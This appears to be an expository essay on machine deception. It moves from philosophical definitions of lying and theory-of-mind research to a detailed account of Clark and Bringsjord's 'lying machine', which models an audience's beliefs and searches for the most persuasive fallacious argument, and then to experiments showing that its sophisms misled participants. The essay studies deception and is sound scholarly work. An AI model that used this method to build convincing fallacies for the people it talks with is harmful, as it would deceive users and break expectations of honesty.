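# Machines that lie: building persuasive deceivers from models of other minds

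## What a machine needs in order to deceive someone

Machine deception is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies agents that lead others into false beliefs. Some of these agents are small programs that use explicit logic and represent the target's beliefs as formulas. Others are language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers usually train further to converse and follow instructions. The targets may be people or other programs. Whether such an agent deceives as a person does, or only produces words that happen to mislead, depends on what deception is and what abilities it requires. Philosophers have argued over the definition since Augustine in the fourth century, and psychologists have studied how children learn to deceive.

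### Lying, misleading and getting it wrong

A woman selling a used car knows that the brakes are close to failing, but when a buyer asks about them, she says they are fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition under which she has lied, because she told someone else something she believed to be false and intended him to believe it. The entry also considers sixteen alternatives, so this definition is not settled. Under it, a lie does not have to be false. If her brother had replaced the brakes overnight without telling her, she would still have lied, although her answer would have been true. She would also have lied if the buyer had not believed her.

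Deceiving is stricter on both points, because "deceive" is a success verb. The seller deceives the buyer only if he ends up with a false belief that she intended him to have and that she believes is false. A common amendment also counts cases where the buyer already has the false belief and the seller maintains it, for example by steering the conversation to the paintwork whenever he is about to ask about the brakes.

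She can do all this without lying. She might truthfully say "It passed its inspection in March" to hide that the brakes have worn out since. Philosophers call misleading someone with a true statement "paltering." She could also say nothing and unscrew the bulb of the warning light. A program could likewise deceive without printing a false sentence.

Now suppose the seller's mechanic wrongly told her the brakes were sound. She repeats this to the buyer, who drives away with the same false belief. She has misled him through an honest error, but many philosophers would not say she deceived him, because she believed what she said.

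A different seller has never looked at the brakes and does not care about them. He says the car "drives like new" because that sells cars. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt (1988) calls this indifference to how things really are the essence of bullshit. A liar has to think she knows the truth, and she designs her falsehood around it. A bullshitter ignores the truth, though what he says may turn out to be correct. On Frankfurt's account, he hides the fact that the truth of his statements is of no central interest to him.

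If the brakes are bad, whether the indifferent seller has deceived the buyer depends on how deception is defined. In a parallel case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it happens to be dangerous. Under the traditional definition, he has not deceived her, because he did not believe the bridge was unsafe. The philosopher Thomas Carson has proposed a looser condition, that the deceiver merely not believe what he gets the other person to believe. Under that definition, Michael has deceived her. The difference rarely matters much among people, but it matters a good deal for machines because it is often unclear whether they have any beliefs about what they say.

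### Theory of mind and its orders

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence others' behavior. The best-known test of it uses puppets. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the watching child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, and to give it the child has to keep a record of where Sally thinks the marble is, separate from where it actually is.

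Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies of false-belief tasks in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* because the findings seemed to conflict. In the early experiments, older preschoolers passed consistently and younger children erred, but later experiments found some understanding at three, or conditions that improved the younger children's answers. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020) surveyed research on lying in *Editors' Review and Introduction*. They reported that children pass the explicit tasks at around four, and noted the puzzling observation that infants of fifteen months already seem to have some implicit form of the ability.

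The order of theory of mind is how deeply beliefs about beliefs are nested. "The buyer believes the brakes are fine" is a first-order attribution. "The buyer believes that I believe the brakes are fine" is second-order, and children begin to manage it at around six. Lies commonly rely on second-order attributions. The buyer cannot see the brake pads, so he takes the seller's word because he thinks she believes it. Some philosophers include this in the definition of lying, so that a liar must intend her listener to think she believes what she says. The encyclopedia's example is a crime boss who suspects a henchman of informing and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss has no hope of persuading the henchman that this is true, but he wants the henchman to think that he believes it.

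A seller who reasons this far can even deceive by telling the truth. If a buyer distrusts everything she says, she can tell him with a grin that the brakes are terrible and expect him to take it as a joke.

Psychologists have had two accounts of how people model other minds, and Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, translated them into terms a programmer could use. In the first, the agent stores beliefs about the other's mental states, much as in a database. In the second, it simulates the other by applying its own reasoning to what it knows of the other's beliefs and desires. Sarkadi treats the two as compatible, with the stored beliefs supplying the premises for the simulation.

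### Does a deceiver need a model of its target?

There is a short argument that deceiving someone requires at least first-order theory of mind. Deception is intentional, so a deceiver chooses her words because of the false belief they will produce. To do that, she must represent the result, such as a buyer who believes the brakes are sound when they are not. She is then representing another mind as holding a false belief, as a child does in the false-belief test when predicting that Sally will look in the basket.

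The second step is the weak one. A child who has twice escaped punishment by saying "no" may say it a third time without thinking about what her mother believes. A seller may aim only to get the buyer to buy, without any view about what the buyer thinks. Both speakers reliably cause false beliefs and benefit from them, but neither plans to cause them. One could reply that this isn't strictly deception, but that makes the conclusion true by definition and leaves open how much misleading happens without a model of the target.

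Evidence about people helps somewhat. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Ding and colleagues studied three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. They taught some of the children about mental-state concepts and a control group about physical concepts. Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) describe the task as a game of hide-and-seek in which a child could gain more by misleading the experimenter about where a sticker was. The children who had learned about minds began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. This is the best of the evidence because the experimenters changed the children's theory of mind and then saw their lying change.

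Theory of mind is related to lying in children, but only weakly. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged two to fourteen and found a correlation of .23, so differences in theory of mind account for only about five percent of the differences in lying. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) followed 97 Chinese children, just under four years old at the start, through three rounds of testing about four months apart. Self-restraint predicted how the children's lying developed, and so did the simpler understanding that people want different things and that what people know depends on what they have had access to. Understanding of false belief did not predict it. Perhaps a first lie needs no more than these simpler abilities, which let a child work out, for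 example, that an adult who was out of the room doesn't know who ate the chocolate.

Keeping a lie going is harder than telling one. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report that four-year-olds can usually tell a lie but often give it away in what they say next, and that children learn to keep their later statements consistent with the lie only at seven or eight. Several of the studies they survey link this skill to second-order theory of mind.

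Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, devised a game to test whether adults fit their lies to the listener. Two players see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten at random, hidden from the receiver, and reports how many were red. The receiver accepts the report or calls it a lie. In one version, an accepted report earns the sender a point for every red marble reported and the receiver a point for every blue one. If the receiver catches a lie, the sender loses five points and the receiver gains five. A receiver who makes a false accusation loses five.

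Suppose the sender is thinking of falsely reporting *k* red marbles, and the receiver would challenge that report with probability *q*. Counting only her own points, the sender can expect

(1 − *q*) × *k* − 5*q*.

A report of ten is worth −3.5 points on average if the receiver challenges it 90% of the time. A report of seven is worth 3.4 if the receiver challenges it 30% of the time. So the best lie depends on *q*, the probability of a challenge, which depends on what the receiver finds plausible and expects a sender to say. Each player therefore has to reason about the other's reasoning, which could lead to an infinite regress. Oey and colleagues avoid this by having each player assume a mixture of opponents who reason to different depths.

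A sender with no such model behaves differently. If she thinks receivers challenge at random, *q* is the same for every report and she should always claim ten. If she is merely uneasy about big lies, she will add a little to the truth. In neither case should it matter how many red marbles are in the box. It did matter to the 212 students who played, against a computer that they took for another person. When the true draw was five and red paid, their average false report was 4.80 with a box that was 20 percent red, 5.48 at 50 percent and 6.33 at 80 percent. (The researchers counted any false report as a lie, including mistakes and reports below the truth, which is how the average can fall under five.)

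Both players saw the same box, so that result could also mean that the students relied on what they themselves found plausible. In a second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver saw only part of the box through a window, while the sender saw both that part and the whole. The sender could therefore know that the receiver had a mistaken idea of the proportions. Senders still tailored their lies to what the receiver believed, even when they knew that belief was wrong. This is good evidence that adults use a model of the listener when a lie carries some risk, but it does not show that they need one to lie.

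### Beliefs inside the machine, or beliefs read off behaviour

On the traditional definition, a deceiver must have a belief and an intention. Such mentalist definitions are easy enough to apply to machines in theory. On Sarkadi's, for example, the deceiver intentionally gets the target to believe something the deceiver believes false, or to disbelieve something the deceiver believes true, in pursuit of some further goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of loose talk about scheming AI, explains that an experimenter would then have to show that the system gives out false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts.

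This is hard to establish, so other researchers define deception by what an agent does. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) goes furthest, leaving out intentions and defining deception only by whether a system's signals lead the receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep both belief and intention but define each functionally, that is, by behaviour alone. They use a diagram of a game that records the chance events, each player's decisions and payoffs, what causes what, and what each player can see when deciding. The diagram makes it possible to work out what a player would have done had things been different.

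They treat belief as acceptance. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. Intention gets a similar treatment: an agent intends to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision, so that it would have decided differently had the effect already been secured. An agent then deceives a target about a proposition when three conditions hold:

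- the agent intends to bring about the target's decision;
- the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
- the agent does not believe it.

The definition excludes honest errors. A tennis umpire who makes a wrong call that he believes is correct has not deceived the player.

Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a war game, in which a weak army defends its position so as to look strong. Their numbers also fit a car lot where nine in ten cars are safe. A program receives each car's inspection result and lists the car as safe or as needing repair. It scores two points for a sale and one for an accurate listing. Buyers see only the listing, and score a point for buying a safe car or refusing an unsafe one. Suppose the program has learned by trial and error to list every car as safe, and buyers buy whatever it lists as safe. Neither side can score more by changing its strategy alone.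 The program scores two points for listing an unsafe car as safe, but only one for listing it accurately.

When the program lists an unsafe car as safe and a buyer purchases it, all three conditions for deception hold. First, the buyer acts as he would if he knew the car was safe, and he would have walked away had he known otherwise, so he falsely believes it is safe. Second, the program lists the car as safe in order to sell it. If buyers had been certain to buy anyway, it could have listed the car accurately and earned the extra point. Third, the program lists every car as safe regardless of the inspection, so it does not count as believing that this one is safe.

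On a mentalist definition, the program has not deceived anyone, because nothing in it, as described, represents what buyers think or amounts to an intention to give anyone a false belief about the brakes. It has a habit that works, and a person with that habit would be closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to the woman who knew about her brakes.

The mentalist and functional verdicts can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose the woman lies about the brakes to a man who believes her, but who wants the car for parts and would have bought it in any condition. A mentalist will say that she deceived him. On the functional definition she did not, because knowing the truth would not have changed what he did, and so he has no belief about the brakes. That seems to me the wrong answer, and it comes from equating belief with acceptance. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be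 enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a middle position. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in crediting a system with a belief to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. On the rival, representational view, a system believes something only if it contains an explicit representation of it. The choice between these views matters most for language models, whose beliefs, if they have any, are much disputed.

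Definitions based only on outcomes face a further objection. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and does not admit it. A researcher who labels single outcomes would mistake this for deceit, although nothing selected the false report for its effect on anyone. The definition of Ward and colleagues correctly excludes this case, because the coins would fall the same way whatever the listener already believed or was going to do.

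An experimenter can tell such cases apart by changing what the target knows and checking whether the message changes too, as Oey and colleagues did with their window. On the car lot, the experimenter would let buyers read the inspection reports and tell the listing program that they can. A program that chose its listings using a model of the buyer should immediately stop calling unsafe cars safe, because the false claim can no longer sell them. A program that had only learned a habit would continue until enough lost sales had trained it out.

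## How the lying machine builds a convincing fallacy

The lying machine is a program that records what its audience believes, predicts what they would conclude from those beliefs, and composes an argument based on its predictions. Micah Clark and Selmer Bringsjord developed it at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. They introduced the approach in *Persuasion technology through mechanical sophistry* (2008), a four-page paper in the proceedings of AISB, an artificial intelligence convention held in Aberdeen. Clark's doctoral thesis described the resulting system two years later, and Clark and Bringsjord returned to it at greater length in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024).

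The machine specialises in sophisms, which are arguments that someone uses to persuade others while knowing or suspecting that they are invalid or have a false premise. The word comes from the sophists, teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece whom Aristotle accused of preferring cleverness to truth.

Clark and Bringsjord point out that arguing has an advantage over simply asserting something, because an argument draws attention away from the speaker and towards a justification that the speaker has designed. In their example, a woman says she didn't eat the last cookie, and her listeners have little to go on except her reputation. If she adds that Jane ate it and that there are crumbs on Jane's blouse, they start thinking about the crumbs.

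### Two stores of beliefs

The machine keeps its beliefs about the world in one store and its beliefs about the audience's beliefs in another. It counts as believing a sentence if the sentence is in the store or follows from what is there. Unlike the car-lot program, the machine explicitly represents what its audience thinks. Clark and Bringsjord deny that language models have any such beliefs. The beliefs in the audience store are second-order because they are about other beliefs, but holding them takes only first-order theory of mind. Some later versions of the program also represent third-order and higher beliefs.

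When the machine reasons about the world, it uses ordinary valid logic. When it reasons from the audience's beliefs, it uses valid logic and also a psychological theory of how people go wrong. It can then compare three things:

- what it believes itself;
- what the audience ought to conclude from their own beliefs, if they reasoned correctly;
- what the audience will probably conclude, given the mistakes people make.

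A user gives the machine a goal, such as persuading the audience that a car's brakes are sound. The machine first forms its own view of the brakes. It then checks whether the audience ought to accept the claim, and whether it can make a convincing case using only premises it thinks they already accept. If it can, it presents the case.

The AISB paper states the condition for deception formally. Let Γ be the machine's beliefs about the world, Σ the beliefs it attributes to the target, and *s* the claim. The machine can deceive the target about *s* when

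(Γ ⊬ *s* or Γ ⊢ ¬*s*) and Σ ⊢* *s*.

Here ⊢ means "validly implies," ⊬ means "does not validly imply," and ⊢* means "would lead someone who reasons like the target to infer." If the machine's beliefs are consistent, the part in brackets only requires that the machine be unable to prove *s*, because consistent beliefs that imply *s* is false cannot also imply *s*. This is close to Carson's loose condition, under which Michael deceives Gertrude about a bridge even though he has no opinion about it.

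The machine isn't limited to fallacies or to falsehoods. It can produce four kinds of argument, which the used car can illustrate:

- **A valid argument for a true conclusion.** The buyer knows that a mechanic fitted good new brakes this morning, so the brakes are sound.
- **A valid argument for a false conclusion.** The buyer wrongly thinks that every car that passes inspection has sound brakes. This car passed, so its brakes must be sound.
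- **A fallacious argument for a true conclusion.** Cars with sound brakes stop quietly, and this car stops quietly, so its brakes are sound. They are, but worn brakes can be quiet too.
- **A fallacious argument for a false conclusion.** The seller makes the same argument about quiet stopping, but the brakes are worn.

A valid argument can reach a false conclusion only from a false premise. So if the audience has no false beliefs to exploit, the machine needs a fallacy to argue for a falsehood, and it has to predict which fallacies people will fail to notice.

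### What people leave out when they reason

The machine bases those predictions on mental models theory, which the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed. According to the theory, which Johnson-Laird (2010) summarises in *Mental models and human reasoning*, people reason by picturing the possibilities that fit what they know or have heard. They accept a conclusion if it holds in all the possibilities they have pictured. Before this theory, psychologists generally thought that people reason by applying formal rules, much as a logician writes a proof.

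Keeping many possibilities in mind is hard, so people picture as little as they can. Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999), in *Illusory inferences*, call this the principle of truth. People picture only the possibilities in which a sentence is true, and in each one only the parts of the sentence that are true there. Given the sentence "Either there is a king in the hand or there is an ace, but not both," they picture a hand with a king and, separately, a hand with an ace. They do not picture the ace being absent from the first hand or the king from the second. They may make a mental note of these absences, but the theory assumes that they soon forget it in all but the simplest cases.

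"If there is a king, there is an ace" brings to mind a hand with both cards and a vague sense that there are other possibilities. People don't usually work out what those possibilities are.

| Sentence | What people picture | What the sentence allows |
|---|---|---|
| There is a king and an ace | king and ace | king and ace |
| There is a king or an ace, but not both | king; ace | king without ace; ace without king |
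| If there is a king, there is an ace | king and ace; something unspecified | king and ace; ace without king; neither card |

These shortcuts usually do no harm, but Johnson-Laird discovered by accident that they can lead to false conclusions. He was debugging his program implementing the theory, and gave it a problem about a hand of cards. When the program represented only what was true, it concluded that there was an ace. When it worked through every possibility, it rejected that conclusion. Johnson-Laird thought the rejection was obviously wrong and searched for a bug, but then worked through the problem by hand and found that the program was right. He and Savary later used the program to search a vast set of inferences for similar cases, and found that they should be relatively rare.

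Such a theory is useful for building a sophist because it predicts particular wrong answers. If people reasoned only with valid rules, all their mistakes would be slips in applying them, and the rules would not predict where those slips would occur.

### The king and the ace

An illusory inference is an invalid step of reasoning that most people think is obviously valid. A simple example has two premises, that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant drink wine and that some of the wine-drinkers there are gourmets. In one experiment that Clark and Bringsjord cite, 78% of people concluded that some of the Frenchmen were gourmets. This doesn't follow, because all the gourmets might be Italian.

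The machine's best-known illusion is harder to see through. A speaker tells a listener that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- If there is a king, there is an ace. (the king statement)
- If there is no king, there is an ace. (the no-king statement)

Almost everyone concludes that there is an ace, but Clark and Bringsjord argue that there cannot be one. Exactly one statement is true, so the other is false. An if-then statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Both statements have the same "then" part, that there is an ace, so whichever statement is false, there is no ace.

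Going through the four possible hands gives the same result.

| Hand | King statement | No-king statement | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and ace | true | true | no |
| King, no ace | false | true | yes |
| Ace, no king | true | true | no |
| Neither card | true | false | yes |

The description fits only the two hands that have no ace.

University at Buffalo's *Introduction to Cognitive Science* puts a jack-and-king version of the puzzle into symbols. With K for "there is a king" and A for "there is an ace," the description becomes

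[(K → A) ∨ (¬K → A)] ∧ ¬[(K → A) ∧ (¬K → A)].

The first half requires at least one statement to be true, which rules out nothing, because a hand with a king automatically makes the no-king statement true and a hand without one automatically makes the king statement true. The second half requires that the statements not both be true. Both are true exactly when there is an ace, whether or not there is a king, so the whole formula reduces to ¬A.

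Mental models theory explains why people arrive at the opposite answer. The king statement makes them picture a hand with a king and an ace, and the no-king statement a hand with an ace and no king. They treat these as the alternatives, see an ace in both, and conclude that there is an ace. But these are the two hands that the description rules out. Johnson-Laird and Savary write that it came as a shock to find that what people picture could have no overlap with what a sentence allows.

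Sixteen Princeton students with no training in logic tried a version of the puzzle in which they were also told that there was a king in the hand. All 16 said that there was an ace. They were as confident about this and a similar illusion as they were about two comparable problems that they nearly always got right, so confusing wording is unlikely to explain their mistake.

The AISB paper turns the illusion into an argument by spelling out the listener's own faulty reasoning. Either there is a king or there isn't. If there is, the king statement guarantees an ace. If there isn't, the no-king statement does. So there is an ace either way. Each step looks reasonable, but the argument relies on both statements when only one of them is true. Clark and Bringsjord hypothesized that people who make a mistake unprompted would accept it even more readily when someone else presents it as an argument.

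The paper also gives a simple recipe for such arguments. It starts with a valid rule, such as inferring A from "K → A *and* ¬K → A," and changes "and" to "or," which makes the rule invalid but leaves it looking much the same. A program following this recipe would not need to model its listener, because the programmer would have supplied the knowledge of human reasoning by choosing a change that people tend to miss.

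### Does the proof depend on what "if" means?

The proof that there is no ace treats "if" as the material conditional of formal logic, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. On this reading, "If there is a king, there is an ace" is true of every hand without a king. Silva (2021), in *Directional Bias*, reports that almost all experts agree that "if" doesn't work this way in ordinary statements, though he argues that they are mistaken. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has also defended the material reading, and van Rooij, Krzyżanowska and Douven dispute his case in *Williamson's Abductive Case for the Material Conditional Account*.

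Suppose a dealer puts an ace in every hand that has a king and in no other hand, and a player picks up a king and an ace. Most English speakers would say that the king statement is true here and the no-king statement is false. So exactly one of the statements is true, and the hand still has an ace. On the material reading, the no-king statement is also true, merely because this hand has a king.

Espino, Orenes and Moreno-Ríos (2024), in *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions*, use a version in which the material reading is especially hard to accept. A robber tells a cashier that only one of two things is true: if the cashier conceals the combination to the safe, the robber will kill the cashier, or if the cashier doesn't conceal it, the robber will kill the cashier. Most people conclude that the robber will kill the cashier either way. The researchers count as valid the conclusion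 that the robber won't kill the cashier.

Johnson-Laird and Savary reply persuasively that "there is an ace" doesn't follow on the other readings either. If the king statement is the false one, there could be a king without an ace. If the dealer gave aces only to hands without a king, a player with a king and no ace would also fit the description. They accept that on some readings nothing follows, but people who are sure that there is an ace would still be wrong.

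The popular answer is correct on one reading, in which the speaker asserts both statements. People often use "or" this way. "If it's sunny we'll eat outside, or if it rains we'll eat in the kitchen" normally commits the speaker to both plans. Johnson-Laird and Savary found the same form in a professor's warning to students that an unexcused absence would earn a zero, "or else" if the absence was excused, other work would count. They present this as an illusion in everyday life, but it could equally show that people use "or else" to join two promises and that the students understood the professor correctly.

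To rule out this explanation, Johnson-Laird and Savary put a puzzle on a website and stated that one of the two clues was true and the other false. Of 20 visitors, 15 still said that there was an ace, and the other five said that there might or might not be. Nobody chose the answer that the material reading supports. Clark and Bringsjord cite this experiment as showing that the illusion persists even when people know that the premise is an exclusive choice between two material conditionals. That overstates the result, because Johnson-Laird and Savary did not tell visitors how to understand "if."

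A third experiment avoided the word. Forty students read that only one of these statements was true: "Albert is here or Betty is here, or both" and "Charlie is here or Betty is here, or both." They also read that Albert and Charlie were definitely not there. Of the students, 85% concluded that Betty was there. They didn't notice that the premises contradict each other, since both statements are true if Betty is there and both are false if she isn't.

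So the objection counts against the proof that there is no ace, but not against the illusion, because a sophism only needs a conclusion that doesn't follow and that people think does. The reading of "if" still matters to the program because it affects what the machine calculates its audience ought to conclude. Clark and Bringsjord made several variants of the program's theory of reasoning, some of which treated "if" as a material conditional and others as a claim about what would be the case.

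### Searching for the cheapest argument

When there are many arguments for the same conclusion, the machine has to choose the one its audience is most likely to accept. In the AISB paper, Clark and Bringsjord defined an argument's credibility as the probability that the audience accepts every necessary step. Suppose one argument has two steps, which people accept 90% and 80% of the time, and another has a single step, which they accept 70% of the time. If the steps are independent, the audience accepts the longer argument with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it is slightly more credible than the shorter one.

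The paper suggested treating the choice as a search for the shortest path between the premises and the conclusion. One way is to give each step a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so that adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The two-step argument then has a length of about 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33, and the one-step argument about 0.36.

The probabilities were hard to find. Most experiments had recorded what people concluded for themselves, but Clark and Bringsjord needed to know what people would accept from someone else. These can differ a lot. Few people who learn that it is raining conclude that it is raining or snowing, but hardly anyone would object if another person did. Most studies also reported only group results, while Clark and Bringsjord wanted to predict how a particular person would respond. They called their model "quite impoverished,"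 but pointed out that it only had to rank arguments correctly.

The version that Clark and Bringsjord describe in 2024 gives each step a cost based on how difficult it is. It searches a hypergraph, which is a network in which a single link can start from several points at once. That suits reasoning, because a conclusion often depends on two premises together. The parts of the network have these meanings:

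- **A node** is a set of mental models, meaning the possibilities that a person would picture at that stage. The search starts from nodes for the premises.
- **An arc** is a step of reasoning. The person either combines two sets of possibilities or notices that one set already covers another.
- **A weight** is the difficulty of a step. It depends on things that psychologists have found to make inferences harder, such as how many possibilities a person has to consider and how many items each one contains.

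A path through the network from the premises to the conclusion is an argument, and the path with the lowest total weight should be the easiest to follow. Clark and Bringsjord chose the weights so that computing time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the network. After finding this path, the program selects which steps to state and which to leave implicit, may reorder them, and puts the result into English. The wording can be stiff because Clark and Bringsjord did not concentrate on style.

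The search finds the easiest argument, and the machine presents it as the most convincing one. Clark and Bringsjord say they use difficulty as a stand-in for credibility partly for "engineering convenience." The assumption is plausible for illusory inferences, which are easy because people leave out the possibilities that would complicate the reasoning. It is less plausible when the audience dislikes the conclusion. A listener who is certain that there is no ace may follow an easy argument that there is one and decide that the argument must be flawed. Clark and Bringsjord's weights measure the effort of reasoning, so they would not capture this resistance.

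### Why Cindy may need a mask after all

Clark and Bringsjord's longest example is an argument that a woman called Cindy does not need to wear a mask. The program starts by saying that at least one of these statements is true:

- If Cindy has recovered from COVID-19, she poses little threat to others. (the recovery statement)
- If Cindy has had the vaccine, she poses little threat to others. (the vaccine statement)

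It adds that Cindy doesn't need a mask if she poses little threat, and that, according to her medical records, she has recovered from COVID-19, been vaccinated, or both. It then argues that she poses little threat in either case, so she doesn't need a mask.

Mental models theory predicts that this argument will seem right. The opening premise makes people imagine that Cindy has recovered, been vaccinated, or both, and that she poses little threat in each case. The medical records fit all three cases, so people conclude that she poses little threat. The conclusion about the mask then follows validly.

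They miss the possibility that one of the two statements is false. Suppose Cindy caught COVID-19 long ago, has since lost her immunity, and never had the vaccine, which would have protected her. The recovery statement is false, because she has recovered and is still a threat. The vaccine statement is true, which satisfies the program's premise that at least one of the two is true. Her medical records are as described, and the premise about masks does not apply to her because it only covers people who pose little threat. All the premises hold, yet she may well need a mask. This counterexample does not depend on the material reading of "if," because the vaccine statement is also true in the everyday sense that the vaccine would have made her safe.

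In formal logic, the claim that at least one of the two statements is true means only that Cindy poses little threat if she has *both* recovered and been vaccinated. The program's argument depends on the much stronger claim that either recovery or vaccination alone is enough. Clark and Bringsjord note that the argument would be valid if her records showed both recovery and vaccination, or if the program had presented both statements as true.

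Clark and Bringsjord anticipate the objection that this reading of the premises is uncharitable. Many readers already believe that both recovery and vaccination offer protection, so they may take the opening premise to mean that either one makes Cindy safe, and the conclusion follows from that reading. Clark and Bringsjord reply that these readers are relying on beliefs outside the argument's "common ground," the supposed facts that everyone involved accepts. The phrase "at least one" leaves open that one of the statements is false, and ignoring this is a mistake. They add that if the text were instructions for defusing a bomb, the reader's sincerity would not protect them.

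Common ground, a technical notion that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced in 1978, is also central to Clark's account of lying. *Common ground*, a chapter on how people use language, defines two people's common ground as, in effect, everything they mutually know, believe and suppose. In *Mendacity and deception*, Clark (2011) includes shared conventions in common ground, such as the expectation that people are sincere when they tell others something. Clark argues that lying always abuses common ground because a liar deliberately breaks the conventions that govern sincerity. Fowler et al. (2017) attribute a related view to the philosopher Andreas Stokke, who holds that assertions serve to create common ground and that liars depend on it.

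The mask argument fits this account well. The program takes its premises from its model of what the audience already accepts, so it may not need to state any false ones. It then asserts that the conclusion "clearly follows," although its own valid reasoning shows that it does not. Because the audience expects anyone who says this to believe it, the assertion is a lie even on the traditional definition, whether or not Cindy needs a mask.

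Clark and Bringsjord are right that the argument as written is invalid, but their reply to the objection is weaker on what persuades the reader. Someone who already believes both statements can reach the conclusion without any fallacy. Clark and Bringsjord concede that prior beliefs might bias readers of this deliberately provocative example, but answer that the effect persisted in trials with neutral topics such as playing cards. The machine's design suggests a further answer, because if its record showed that the audience accepted both statements, the machine could argue validly from them without the illusion.

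## Whether people believed the lying machine

Clark and Bringsjord expected people to accept a fallacy in someone else's argument more readily than they would commit it themselves. Clark tested this in two experiments for the 2010 thesis, and *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* reports the results. Both used short, multi-step logic problems about neutral subjects such as playing cards.

Half of the problems were ordinary ones, on which mental models theory predicts that people will reason correctly. For example, a hand contains a king or an ace but not both, and it contains a king. People should have no trouble concluding that there is no ace. The other half were trick problems, on which the theory predicts a mistake, as it does for the king-ace illusion. (Clark called these control and experimental items.)

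### Grading other people's answers

Clark divided the participants in the first experiment into three groups. Group A solved the problems alone. Group B saw each problem with a bad handmade argument, which followed neither correct logic nor the mistakes that the theory predicts. Group C saw each problem with an argument from the lying machine, which was valid for ordinary problems and a sophism for trick ones. As a pretext, Clark asked groups B and C to grade other people's answers. All participants chose answers and rated their confidence, and groups B and C also rated their agreement with each argument from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

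The main measure was the accuracy gap, which is the percentage of ordinary problems someone gets right minus the percentage of trick problems they get right. Someone who is right on 90% of ordinary problems and 60% of trick problems has a gap of 30 points. Someone who never makes a mistake has no gap, and someone who always answers as the theory predicts has a gap of 100 points.

| Group | Task | Mean accuracy gap |
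|---|---|---|
| A | solved the problems alone | 22.2 points |
| B | graded bad handmade arguments | 32.1 points |
| C | graded the machine's arguments | 68.3 points |

A gap of 68.3 points means group C got at most 31.7% of the trick problems right, even if it made no mistakes on the ordinary ones.

Clark compared the groups with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants together and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They did, both for the accuracy gap (χ² = 14.26) and for accuracy on the trick problems alone (χ² = 14.59). Differences this large would arise less than once in a thousand times if the groups were really alike. Clark then compared the groups in pairs:

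| Groups compared | Difference in average rank, accuracy gap | Difference in average rank, trick problems | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 19.8 | 20.8 | 13.5 |
| C and B | 17.3 | 15.2 | 14.1 |

Groups A and B did not differ significantly on either measure. On the trick problems, the difference between C and B was only just significant.

These thresholds also indicate how many people took part. The standard formula is

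threshold = 2.394 × √[*N*(*N* + 1)/12 × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *N* is the total number of participants and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups being compared. The published thresholds fit 24 people in group A and 20 in each of the others. With only 64 people, the experiment could detect a large effect but not measure its size precisely.

The graders' ratings of the arguments followed the same pattern. Group B generally disagreed with the handmade arguments, while group C generally agreed with the machine's. People who agreed more also had larger accuracy gaps, and Clark and Bringsjord conclude that the more agreeable an argument is, the more likely people are to affirm its conclusion. This finding adds little, because someone who thinks an answer is wrong is unlikely to rate the argument for it highly.

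Participants in all three groups were very confident, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The people who worked alone were overconfident too, so the overconfidence cannot be attributed to the machine.

### How much the arguments added

People make mistakes on trick problems even without the machine's arguments, so group A is the most important comparison. Its gap of 22.2 points between ordinary and trick problems was fairly small. Clark and Bringsjord report that groups A and B did so well on the ordinary problems that there was little room for improvement. If group A got 90% of those right, for example, it got about 68% of the trick problems right. These problems were therefore much less misleading than the original king-ace puzzle, which fooled all 16 of Johnson-Laird and Savary's Princeton students. The machine's arguments made people much more likely to get the trick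 problems wrong.

Clark and Bringsjord write that group C chose the answer that the arguments supported more than twice as often as the other groups did. The accuracy gaps do not show this. If every problem had two possible answers, the share of answers that matched the theory's predictions was

(100 + accuracy gap) / 2.

That gives 61% for group A and 84% for group C, about 1.4 times as high. On the trick problems alone, where the theory's predictions are wrong, the share may have more than doubled.

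An argument can also widen the accuracy gap in two ways, by leading people to a wrong answer on a trick problem or to a right answer on an ordinary one. Group C did slightly, but not significantly, better than the others on the ordinary problems. The gap therefore measures how persuasive the machine was, and accuracy on the trick problems is a better measure of how far it misled people.

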